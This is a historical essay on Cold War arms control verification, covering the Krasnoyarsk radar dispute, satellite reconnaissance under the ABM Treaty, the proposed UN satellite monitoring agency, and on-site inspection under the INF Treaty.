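In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, where they are useful mainly for warning of missile attack. An inland radar looking across the country's own territory could also track incoming missiles for interceptors to shoot down. American negotiators had cared about this because such radars took five to seven years to build, so they would be the first visible sign of a nationwide defence.

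*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) traces the dispute that followed. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia. Its receiver building was about 82 metres high, but American satellites had missed it for a year or more, probably because analysts had no reason to search that region closely.

The two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose, though neither disputed its location or the direction it faced. The Soviet delegation in the Standing Consultative Commission said that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty did not restrict, and that nobody could judge compliance before it began operating. Its design and position were poorly suited to space tracking, and even critics of President Reagan's policy found the explanation unconvincing. Still, the American case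 depended on an inference about purpose, and in 1985 SIPRI thought that the radar might serve an anti-satellite programme.

In January 1984 the administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the qualification. In December 1985 it wrote that the violation went to the heart of the treaty and, with other activities, suggested that Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory. The CIA, however, concluded in June 1986 that the radar's main job was to detect and track ballistic missiles, closing the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. An early-warning radar in that place would still have broken the treaty, but it would have been much less threatening than part of a nationwide defence. The administration was therefore right about the breach but exaggerated its importance.

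The commission made no progress, and from January 1985 ministers and then the two leaders took over the dispute. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered deals and do not seem to have repeated the space-tracking story in private. Under one deal, Moscow would stop work on the radar if Washington stopped modernising its own early-warning radars in Greenland and England, which the Soviet government said broke the same treaty. The United States refused, saying it was allowed to modernise existing radars.

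In 1988 the Reagan administration said it would conclude no new treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow had dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had been a clear violation of the ABM Treaty.

The episode bears out Iklé's warning. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders who approved the radar knew the Americans would probably find it, but expected a response they could accept. They credit the outcome mostly to American persistence, but acknowledge that Moscow might have held out longer without Gorbachev. The two causes are difficult to separate, because Washington had pressed the complaint since 1983 but succeeded only when the Soviet government wanted better relations and a strategic arms treaty.

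### Washington rereads the treaty

While the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty, it was changing its view of what the treaty banned. In 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying space-based anti-missile systems, but on 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed development and testing of systems that used new technologies.

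The argument depended on how to read Article II, which defined an anti-missile system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, "currently" meant that the list only described the technology of 1972, so Article V also covered an orbiting laser designed to destroy missiles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only the listed components. A separate agreed statement dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles" and required the two governments to discuss limits on them. In his view, a country could develop and test such systems in the meantime, but not deploy them.

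The traditional reading seems stronger. "Currently" is a strange word in a list meant to be permanent, and a ban on space-based systems would have achieved little if it left out the technologies most likely to work in space. The negotiators had settled some similar doubts in writing. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a 1972 exchange in which the Soviet delegation confirmed that the ban on mobile systems ruled out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. But no outside body had authority to interpret the treaty, and the Standing Consultative Commission could only discuss a Soviet complaint about the new reading.

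The strongest resistance came from within the American political system. After protests from Congress and the allies, the administration said the new reading was legally correct but that its programme would keep to the old one for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the negotiating record and rejected Sofaer's conclusion in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that only the new reading would allow, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading.

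The reinterpretation differed from Krasnoyarsk because the Soviet Union had spent years building a prohibited radar, whereas the United States had announced a right it did not fully use. But both governments read the treaty in their own favour, and each would have risked losing before a neutral tribunal.

### Would an outside ruling have helped?

One objection to national judgement is that it is partisan. According to SIPRI, American intelligence staff in the 1970s tended to screen out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating, but under Reagan they tended to interpret such signs as violations. Other governments learn more about American politics than about Soviet compliance from such changes. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* also describes the Reagan administration's public argument that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. It reports that many of the officials who used this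 argument opposed any such ban.

National verdicts can also fail to persuade allies. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. SIPRI thought this violation had probably never happened. Roberts writes that the failure to prove the charge led many American allies to conclude that they could not rely on American evidence. The allies also doubted how serious Krasnoyarsk was, even though the Americans were right about it.

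How much this matters depends on who has to respond. Washington needed no help to refuse to sign a strategic arms treaty, so it could press the Krasnoyarsk complaint while its allies doubted that complaint. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. An article in the National Interest (2014) opposed calls to leave that or other treaties, and proposed better tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe to reduce the benefit of cheating. This would require the use of allies' territory, and probably their trust in the evidence.

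Koch and colleagues think that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce, because a violator cannot exploit divisions among many parties. They point out that Krasnoyarsk was the only success among their four cases and the only purely bilateral one. This is thin evidence, since the others involved Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, and none of those countries had a leader like Gorbachev. But it suggests that having more parties judge the violation would not necessarily have led to a faster settlement.

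An outside ruling on the Krasnoyarsk radar would have had some advantages. The radar's location was undisputed, the rule was clear, and a competent panel could have rejected the space-tracking story by 1985 or 1986. Its finding would have answered the allies' doubts about whether the radar violated the treaty, though not their doubts about its military importance. It might also have helped Gorbachev, who had inherited the radar, to overrule the officials responsible for it. He could have presented the decision as respect for international law instead of surrender to Reagan.

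Before 1985, however, Moscow would probably have ignored a ruling against it or refused to let the panel hear the case. After that, its leaders seem to have understood that their explanation was weak, and were holding out for something in return. A ruling would have weakened their bargaining position but could not have forced them to remove the radar. A fair panel would also have had to hear the Soviet complaint about the American radars in Greenland and England, which might have taken years. At best, a panel might have ended the dispute a year or two sooner.

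In return, the United States would have had to let the same panel rule on its reinterpretation. The Reagan administration would probably have lost, and a binding ruling would have restricted the president's favourite defence programme. Washington had good reason to think it could win the argument over Krasnoyarsk without taking that risk.

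## National technical means as a substitute for an inspectorate

Washington could accuse Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar without an inspectorate's help because American satellites had photographed it. The United States had been recovering film from spy satellites since August 1960. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, explains how two types of satellite worked together. CORONA satellites photographed huge areas in enough detail to show buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took much sharper pictures of a few sites, and analysts used these pictures to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. Capsules carried the film back to Earth, and analysts might wait several days to see it.

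A delay of several days mattered little, because nobody could build a missile base that quickly. In 1968 an American intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. The analysts were sure that CORONA satellites would have photographed any new complex.

This confidence gradually changed the American position on inspection. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a conference paper by a RAND analyst, reports that some American arms control specialists argued as early as 1965 that the United States could verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspection. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, publicly suggested relying on "our own unilateral capability". By the summer of 1968 the government was privately willing to do so, but it kept asking for on-site inspection for about two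 more years, until Moscow flatly refused in 1970.

### What satellites could and could not count

Satellites worked well for counting large objects that stayed in one place or took a long time to build. Missile silos were ideal targets, and submarines and bombers were nearly as good. Satellites were much less useful for anything small, mobile or indoors. Perry assessed whether national technical means could verify each of a set of limits that the United States proposed in March 1977.

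| Proposed limit | Could satellites and other sensors verify it? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total launchers, "heavy" missiles, new silos, flight tests | Yes | Disguised improvements to existing missiles |
| Number of missiles with several warheads | No | They look the same as similar missiles with one |
| Ban on mobile intercontinental missiles | Possibly, though a numerical limit would be much harder | The parts can travel on ordinary roads and railways |
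| Range of cruise missiles | No | Another 15 or 20 centimetres of fuel tank could double the range of one design |
| Soviet promise not to use the Backfire bomber against the United States | No | Refuelling in the air extends any bomber's range |

The 1972 agreements dealt mostly with things satellites could see. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one near its capital and one near a field of missile silos, and a third would have been hard to hide. The companion agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes. A count of launchers leaves out stored and newly produced missiles. It also treats a silo as one launcher whether its missile carries one warhead or several, and the negotiators put off the problem of multiple warheads.

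American spy satellites made it harder to ban tests of missiles with multiple warheads. In 1969 American officials considered stopping such tests on both sides by banning the release of several objects in space. But the satellites also released several objects, their film capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT carried two each, and a new satellite called HEXAGON would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, reported that neither weight, drag, propulsion nor the time and place of release would reliably distinguish a film capsule from a warhead. American officials also objected that the ban would stop their own tests but perhaps not secret Soviet ones.

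Governments could also leave equipment in view to make their weapons easier to monitor by satellite. Perry cites a report that Moscow agreed to leave special handling equipment beside the silos where it was installing missiles with multiple warheads. American satellites could photograph the equipment but could not see inside the missiles. Washington therefore got some of the information an inspector might have collected, but had to trust that Moscow was displaying the equipment at every such silo.

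The people who ran the satellites were less confident in them than the diplomats were. One NRO officer wrote that a colleague needed to "temper the optimism" of officials preparing for the talks. Perry complained that most published estimates gave little weight to cloud, darkness and equipment failure. The NRO calculated that, in the worst case, monitoring a treaty would require six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT missions a year instead of four of each, which would cost an extra $144 million. Some of the extra flights would photograph every built-up area twice in six months to look for mobile anti-missile launchers.

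National monitoring had a practical advantage over an inspectorate, because most of it would have continued without a treaty. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, expected the satellites to concentrate on threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". An inspectorate would have needed new staff, equipment and funding in addition to the satellites.

### Article XII

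The phrase "national technical means" grew out of the test ban talks. Perry found negotiators discussing "existing means of detection" in 1961, and he credits the Soviet side with the word "technical". SIPRI dates the full phrase's first use in a treaty to 1972. Perry thought it appeared in the 1963 test ban treaty, but that treaty has no verification clause.

Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains three commitments. Each country will use its own technical means to verify the other's compliance, in a way "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither will interfere with means the other uses in this way. And neither will deliberately conceal anything to impede verification. The agreement on offensive weapons repeated these terms. The commitments depend on each other, since permission to observe is of little use if the other side can shoot down the satellites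 or cover its silos.

The commitment on concealment exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so. Perry reports that American officials later thought Moscow had taken unfair advantage of this exemption. But without it, the two governments would have had to agree on which existing buildings hid too much, and they would probably have needed inspectors to settle the question.

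The treaty does not say what national technical means are, although it defines many less important terms. According to SIPRI, the United States considered some methods too sensitive to mention and thought a partial list might leave the unlisted ones unprotected. Americans who had taken part in the negotiations usually attributed the Soviet silence to the listening stations that the United States ran in third countries. Moscow did not want to recognise these stations, and Washington would not accept a definition that left them out.

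A few months before the treaty was signed, the two delegations nearly settled whether Article XII affected current monitoring practices. The Americans planned to read out a statement that the article did not require any change in those practices, and the Soviet delegation had agreed not to reply. On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds and said they would reply that the article was adequate as it stood. In response, the American military chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA preferred no formal statement. Coyle worried that, without an agreed statement, Moscow might later challenge the satellites or the listening stations.

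Moscow kept open the option of challenging reconnaissance satellites. A 1979 Soviet article on space law maintained that a satellite acted unlawfully if it gathered intelligence other than that needed to check a treaty. Nobody could have applied this rule in practice, since the same photograph can serve both purposes. SIPRI thought an attack on a satellite was very unlikely in peacetime, but both superpowers continued to develop anti-satellite weapons.

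The two governments could accept vagueness about national technical means because each knew what its own satellites did and could guess what the other's did. An international inspectorate could not have operated on such vague terms, because its members would have had to agree in writing on what its staff could look at. Both superpowers were avoiding that discussion.

### Why the satellites stayed half-secret

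The superpowers had learned to tolerate each other's satellites without agreeing to do so. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union called American reconnaissance from space illegal and threatened to ask a UN subcommittee to condemn it. American diplomats answered that observing a country from space was like observing it from the high seas. They also privately briefed friendly governments on what was at stake in the UN debates.

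Soviet policy on satellite reconnaissance changed in 1963. Dorn recounts that in July Khrushchev offered to show Soviet satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister. On 9 September the Soviet delegate to the UN's legal subcommittee on space omitted the usual complaint about spying from his speech. Moscow never explained the change, but SIPRI thinks it most likely happened because Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be against the United States and for watching other countries.

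The Soviet government still considered overhead photography dangerous. Khrushchev had rejected Open Skies because aerial photographs would help the Americans choose targets, and satellites became one of the main sources of information for American target planning. But satellites, unlike aircraft over Soviet territory, were not easy to shoot down. The Soviet government lost some of the secrecy it had been trying to protect from inspectors, but it got satellites of its own in return.

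American silence probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate spy satellites. In 1961 the Kennedy administration forbade officials to discuss the satellites in public, and the rule lasted until President Carter acknowledged them in 1978. SIPRI suggests that the silence helped Soviet supporters of reconnaissance overcome colleagues who wanted to treat satellites like spy planes. A public boast would have forced Moscow to respond. The secrecy also made it harder for the Soviet Union to learn what the cameras could see and to hide things from them.

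The disadvantage of national technical means was that Congress and the public had to trust a verification method that officials would not describe. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, suggested that the United States build an open satellite system solely to verify a treaty. If a secret satellite discovered a violation, the government could base a public complaint on the open system. The Nixon administration did not take up the idea. The National Reconnaissance Office opposed any official statement that the United States conducted satellite reconnaissance, even while negotiators were drafting a treaty that depended on it.

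By the late 1970s, secrecy about satellite photographs had started to damage arms control. SIPRI thought Carter might have released some to win support for SALT II if the intelligence agencies had not been so used to hiding them. The Soviet government already knew the satellites existed, so the secrecy was keeping American voters and legislators from seeing evidence that might have reassured them.

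### The French proposal

On 25 May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed that the United Nations set up an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. In a memorandum a few days later, the French Government said that two countries had developed a new way to verify disarmament and that the whole international community should be able to use it. The agency would help check compliance with treaties and establish the facts in disputes between states. It would grow in three stages, and a UN-appointed group of experts later estimated the costs.

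| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A centre to process and interpret data from other countries' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run (1980 prices), plus any payment for data |
| 2 | Ground stations receiving data directly from those satellites | $6–8 million per station, or $60–80 million for ten |
| 3 | Its own satellites | $300–400 million for one, or about $1 billion for three |

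The French plan protected states' sovereignty. The agency could offer to monitor a treaty already in force, but every party had to accept. If one state suspected another of a violation, the agency would need the suspect's consent before it investigated. The Security Council could also ask for an investigation, but either superpower could veto the request. Neither superpower would have had to let the agency examine the SALT agreements.

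On 14 December 1978 the UN General Assembly voted by 121 to none to study the idea of an international satellite monitoring agency, with 18 abstentions that included the United States and the Soviet bloc. The experts' preliminary report, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (United Nations, 1979), found that setting up the agency in stages was technically feasible. The agency would need images with a resolution of about 3 to 5 metres to find large weapons and bases, and about half a metre to identify most types of weapon. Civilian satellites were approaching the coarser standard, but only a few national systems met the finer one. The experts acknowledged that satellites could not verify the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed, and could only partly verify the 1963 test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

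The United Nations' final report, *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), found nothing in international law to stop such an agency from operating satellites. According to Dorn, it concluded that even the full version would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual spending on arms. In the early stages, setting up the processing centre and ten ground stations, and running the centre for a year, would have cost less than the $144 million that the NRO had estimated for its extra flights.

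### The states without satellites

The United Nations' *Vérification des accords de désarmement et renforcement de la sécurité internationale* (1979) contains the views that governments submitted on the proposal. Austria made the clearest complaint. It wrote that strategic nuclear weapons endangered every country, but only the countries that owned them could observe them and check on each other. Austria thought this was a major reason why other states distrusted the nuclear powers. It added that in a crisis a frightened government might misread its own satellite pictures and start a war by mistake, and that an independent reading might prevent this.

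A suspected nuclear test soon gave the complaint more force. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded flashes of light that might have come from a nuclear explosion near South Africa. According to SIPRI, a panel convened by the president's science adviser concluded that the satellite "probably did not see a nuclear explosion", but a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory thought there had been one. Angola, Mozambique and Zimbabwe had the most reason to worry about a South African bomb, but they had no means of checking for themselves. Washington kept the data secret, so nobody could show them the evidence if they suspected that the American interpretation was political.

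An international satellite would have given these countries the data, but perhaps not a clear answer, since American specialists with full access could not agree on one. The UN experts recognised that handing out raw data would favour countries with the skill to interpret them, and that if the agency interpreted the data itself, its own analysts might disagree. In that case, the experts suggested sending governments more than one analysis. This would have been honest, but a small country hoping for a clear answer might not have found it very useful.

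Canada, which supported the study, also pointed out that observation satellites tend to collect more than a treaty requires, so the agency would have to limit how much data it asked for. SIPRI compared the agency with the IAEA, which confines its inspectors to particular places and tasks. It is harder to limit what a sharp photograph of a whole region shows. The agency could have restricted access to its pictures, but each restriction would have made it harder for other countries to check its conclusions.

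### What the superpowers were protecting

The American government told the UN in 1979 that the proposed satellite monitoring agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It doubted that the agency's members could agree on how to make decisions or who would control the data. It said that interpreting satellite pictures was complicated and often required information from other sources, and that the cost would be prohibitive. It also said that states should design verification for each treaty, and concluded that the parties to a treaty could verify it best themselves.

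The Soviet representative complained that a monitoring body with no connection to actual disarmament would "simply create the appearance of doing something". This resembled Khrushchev's earlier objection to inspection before disarmament. The Soviet government also questioned whether the agency would be legal. In December 1982, when the General Assembly asked for a report on how to set it up, the Soviet Union switched from abstaining to voting against. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with the United States among 11 abstainers.

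The American objection about interpretation was sound, and the UN experts also thought that satellite pictures would often need support from other evidence. The objection about cost was weak, especially for the early stages. Both governments were right that an agency with no treaties to verify might have had little to do, but France had offered the agency's services for existing treaties, and the treaties whose weapons were most suitable for counting were the superpowers' own. The Soviet legal objection was hard to reconcile with Article XII, under which Moscow had accepted monitoring by satellite, and it was not obvious that international law allowed two countries to photograph the world but forbade the UN to do so.

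The superpowers' desire to keep their weapons secret explains little of their refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union had already photographed each other's silos by satellite, so the agency could hardly have revealed much to either of them, although it might have helped China or other countries. A better explanation is that they wanted to keep their satellites' capabilities secret. The agency would at first have relied on data from the superpowers, and sharp pictures would have revealed what their cameras could do. But they could have withheld their best pictures, and this concern did not apply to satellites the agency launched itself.

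The best evidence suggests that the superpowers wanted to protect their intelligence monopoly. Admiral Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, supported the American position in 1978. In 1985 he wrote that it had been a mistake and that the United States had wanted "exclusive control over the data". By then he thought Washington could share much of its older satellite technology without risk. Turner spoke only for the American side, and no Soviet official seems to have been as frank. But Moscow also used its satellites to follow wars and crises around the world and would have lost some of that advantage too.

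Each government's freedom to interpret the evidence also mattered, though less directly. Under the French plan, the agency could not have ruled on SALT without both countries' consent, but it might still have published pictures that contradicted an accusation or embarrassed an ally. A government that alone holds the evidence can choose what to reveal and when, as Washington did with the flashes near South Africa. In practice, it is difficult to separate the monopoly on evidence from the freedom of interpretation it gave each government.

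The superpowers' monopoly on satellite imagery was ending anyway. France went ahead with a commercial satellite, SPOT, in partnership with Sweden and Belgium. According to *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986), the satellite's pictures would show details as small as 10 metres. That was too coarse to identify most weapons but good enough to make a secret airfield harder to hide.

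### The six-nation offer

In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt in American and Soviet nuclear tests. Their proposal was more modest than the French one because it covered a single activity, and seismographs, which reveal far less than cameras, could do much of the monitoring.

Moscow welcomed the offer of neutral monitors, but Washington did not accept it. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so neutral monitors would have been a small concession for Moscow and would have put pressure on the Americans. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and would probably have refused a halt whoever monitored it, so its response is weak evidence of what it thought about neutral monitors.

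The change in the Soviet attitude was more than propaganda. On 14 July 1986 Gorbachev told a group of scientists that his government would accept any form of control, "both national and international", including on-site inspection. It had already let private American scientists install seismic instruments near its main test site. When the UN asked governments that year for their views on verification, the Soviet Union repeated that it would accept international inspection, and the United States did not reply.

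## Reciprocal inspection: letting in the rival but no third party

By the summer of 1986 Gorbachev was offering to accept both foreign and international inspectors. The two governments still agreed to inspect each other rather than set up a third-party inspectorate, so Soviet fear of spying cannot fully explain why they rejected one.

### Why Moscow opened up

The first Westerners to monitor a Soviet nuclear test site worked outside government. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July the Americans had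 placed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the instruments had no Soviet explosions to record. Moscow therefore gave away little, but it let foreigners into an area it had kept closed.

A bigger change came at a 35-nation security conference in Stockholm. At the end of August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the conference that his government would accept on-site inspection of its territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. Under the agreement reached in September, a state could send four inspectors to a large military exercise in another country, and the host could not refuse. There were only five such inspections in 1987. President Reagan welcomed the agreement but said that a treaty to reduce or limit forces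 would need very different inspections (Reagan Library, 1986).

The Stockholm negotiators did discuss a small role for neutral countries. Moscow wanted the host country to fly the inspectors. NATO governments feared that the host might supply defective planes and suggested neutral ones instead, another edition of the Los Angeles Times' *The World* reported. In the missile talks a year later, the United States offered to let each host fly visiting inspectors in its own aircraft if Moscow accepted the other U.S. inspection procedures.

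Gorbachev had several reasons to accept inspectors. He wanted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and then a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons, before Reagan left office. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that only a major Soviet initiative would get Washington to negotiate seriously in the time left. The next day the Politburo agreed to stop tying the missile treaty to the disputes over strategic weapons and missile defence. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove American missiles that could reach Soviet targets very quickly. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the bargain hugely unequal but write that Soviet leaders still considered it in the national interest.

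Inspection had probably also become less dangerous. Unlike Khrushchev, Gorbachev had a large missile force, and American satellites had been counting it for years. Since the treaty would abolish a whole class of missiles, a list of their bases would soon be little use for planning an attack. Gorbachev's concession was large, but Khrushchev had also offered to accept inspection where weapons were being abolished.

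### Inspection under the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors. Harahan (1993), the agency's official historian, describes the arrangements in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five Western European countries. Escorts from the inspected side stayed with the visitors throughout. In the first year the two countries had the right to carry out more than 340 inspections.

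| Type of inspection | What the inspectors did | Timing or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Counted the missiles, launchers and equipment that the other side had declared | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | During the first three years |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped its banned activity | After the site closed |
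| Short-notice | Looked for banned missiles at designated sites | Up to 20 a year in the first three years, then fewer |
| Continuous | Watched the gates and perimeter of one factory in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for at most 13 years |

During the baseline inspections, the two sides recorded 7,681 items covered by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A later tally on the FAS site gives 452 American inspections and 270 visits by foreign teams to American sites, not counting the permanent posts at the factories.

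Those posts were the most intrusive part of the treaty. In October 1987 Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20, a banned missile, closely resembled that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The same plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled both. To show that it was no longer making SS-20s, Moscow offered to let American inspectors live beside the plant and monitor it while it continued to produce strategic weapons. They could image the inside of every missile canister that left, and open eight a year to measure the stages. Up to six times a year, the Soviet side also had to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles so that American satellites could photograph them.

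In return, Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made parts for the banned Pershing II missile and was still making stages for other missiles. The main purpose of this post was probably to make the arrangement equal, since no similar confusion between missiles seems to have made it necessary.

Disputes went to a Special Verification Commission made up of the parties to the treaty. Like the commission that had discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar, it had no neutral member who could decide between them.

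### Washington's demand for inspection anywhere

The inspectors could visit only the sites listed in the treaty, though the United States had originally asked for much more. On 12 March 1987 it proposed short-notice inspection of any site where one side suspected the other of hiding missiles, and the host would have no right to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) reported that the plan would also put about 200 Soviet inspectors at six to 14 American missile facilities. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that the United States was the more open society and so had more to learn from the exchange. Secretary of State George Shultz was less comfortable, saying that it was easy to talk about verification, but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter".

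According to the National Security Archive, Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting inspection at "any time and place", and in April Gorbachev offered Shultz more than the US government was ready for. The official American history of the talks, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), gives a less favorable account of the Soviet side. It says that the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out the inspection of suspect sites, and that Soviet negotiators then demanded access to American military bases in every third country but could not explain important parts of their own scheme.

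The two accounts are compatible if Gorbachev had accepted the principle and his negotiators were demanding a lot in return. Either way, Washington had to start planning for Soviet inspectors.

In late August the Reagan administration withdrew most of the demand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that, according to officials, the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to keep inspectors away from places where they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want inspectors near their sensitive bases. Time reported that the opponents were afraid Moscow might agree, and quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American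 missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

The administration had a better argument for limiting inspection than avoiding embarrassment. In July, Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, whereas earlier drafts had let each side keep 100 warheads. Under a total ban, any missile that a satellite or an inspector found would be a violation, so there was less need to search everywhere. That was true, but it was only part of the reason. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, explained the decision a week after the treaty was signed, in a speech filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said that only inspection at any time and place could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States was not in American interests.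 He thought the risk was acceptable because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles or train troops to use them without being detected.

The American agencies raised much the same objection that Soviet governments had raised for thirty years. Once Moscow stopped refusing inspection, American officials had to decide what they were willing to show.

These officials objected to *Soviet* inspectors, but by the arms control agency's account, Washington weighed admitting them to suspect sites against settling for narrower inspections, not against using neutral inspectors. Neutral inspectors might not have satisfied the intelligence agencies anyway, because the agencies would have wanted to hide their listening equipment from any foreigner. But secrecy is a poor explanation for excluding third parties from the declared missile sites, where both governments were willing to admit their main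 enemy.

### What the rival's inspectors could offer

Reciprocal inspection had three advantages that a neutral inspectorate would have found hard to match. First, each government had to live with whatever it demanded. Washington's retreat in August 1987 is the best example. If a neutral body had been doing the inspecting, Washington could have kept asking for broad powers while hoping that most of the searches would take place in the Soviet Union. Because Soviet inspectors would be entering American plants, it had to find a level of access that both sides could tolerate. Although the Soviet Union had four times as many sites to open, the two sides had equal rights, and each could see what it was getting for its concessions.

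The second advantage was that each government had its own experts on site. Some of the first American inspectors and escorts had served in units that operated the missiles the United States was about to destroy. Others had been military attachés in Moscow, and many were Russian linguists. They knew what to look for. A neutral agency could have hired good engineers, but few people outside the two countries' armed forces and weapons industries had worked with such missiles.

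Third, each side could retaliate quickly and in proportion. If Soviet guards delayed the Americans at Votkinsk, American guards could delay the Soviet team at Magna. Neither side could retaliate this way against an international agency, which had no missile plant to inspect. The threat of retaliation also protected secrets, because each government knew that if its inspectors exceeded their rights, they would invite the same treatment at home. Precautions were still considerable. For example, the FBI chose the On-Site Inspection Agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.

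The United States and the Soviet Union had a separate reason to prefer each other's inspectors when inspections came close to warheads. Both knew how to build hydrogen bombs, so an inspector from one might learn useful details about the other's designs but not how to make a bomb. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons might learn things that would help it build one. An international staff drawn from many countries would therefore risk spreading weapon knowledge in a way that inspections between the two superpowers would not.

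This argument is sound for warheads, but it can't explain the absence of outsiders from the INF Treaty. Each side removed the nuclear devices and guidance systems before it destroyed the missiles, so even the rival's inspectors did not examine them. In 1987 the Department of Energy worried about Soviet visitors learning weapon technology, and there is little sign that fear of third countries influenced the decision to exclude outsiders. Neutral inspectors could have counted missile canisters or watched soldiers cut up launchers without learning how to build a bomb.

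The wish to keep control was a stronger reason. Washington insisted on a bilateral treaty, partly to keep British and French weapons out of it. Soviet teams would be visiting bases in five allied countries, but the United States and those allies agreed that the allies would not negotiate directly with Moscow over the treaty. The allies permitted the visits in a separate agreement with Washington and in diplomatic notes. They helped to shape the inspection rules but had no seat on the commission that would discuss violations. A government that would not share that role with its closest allies was unlikely to give it to a neutral country. Moscow seems to have been more flexible by then, having welcomed the six-nation offer to monitor a test halt, so the reluctance in these years was more American than Soviet.

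### The missile that ended the treaty

The inspections worked well but were temporary. All monitoring under the treaty stopped on 1 June 2001, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, although the ban on the missiles remained. From then on, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to find violations, and neither could respond to one by withholding inspections.

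In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge. The two sides disagreed sharply about what the missile could do, and no outside body had the authority to examine it and decide who was right.

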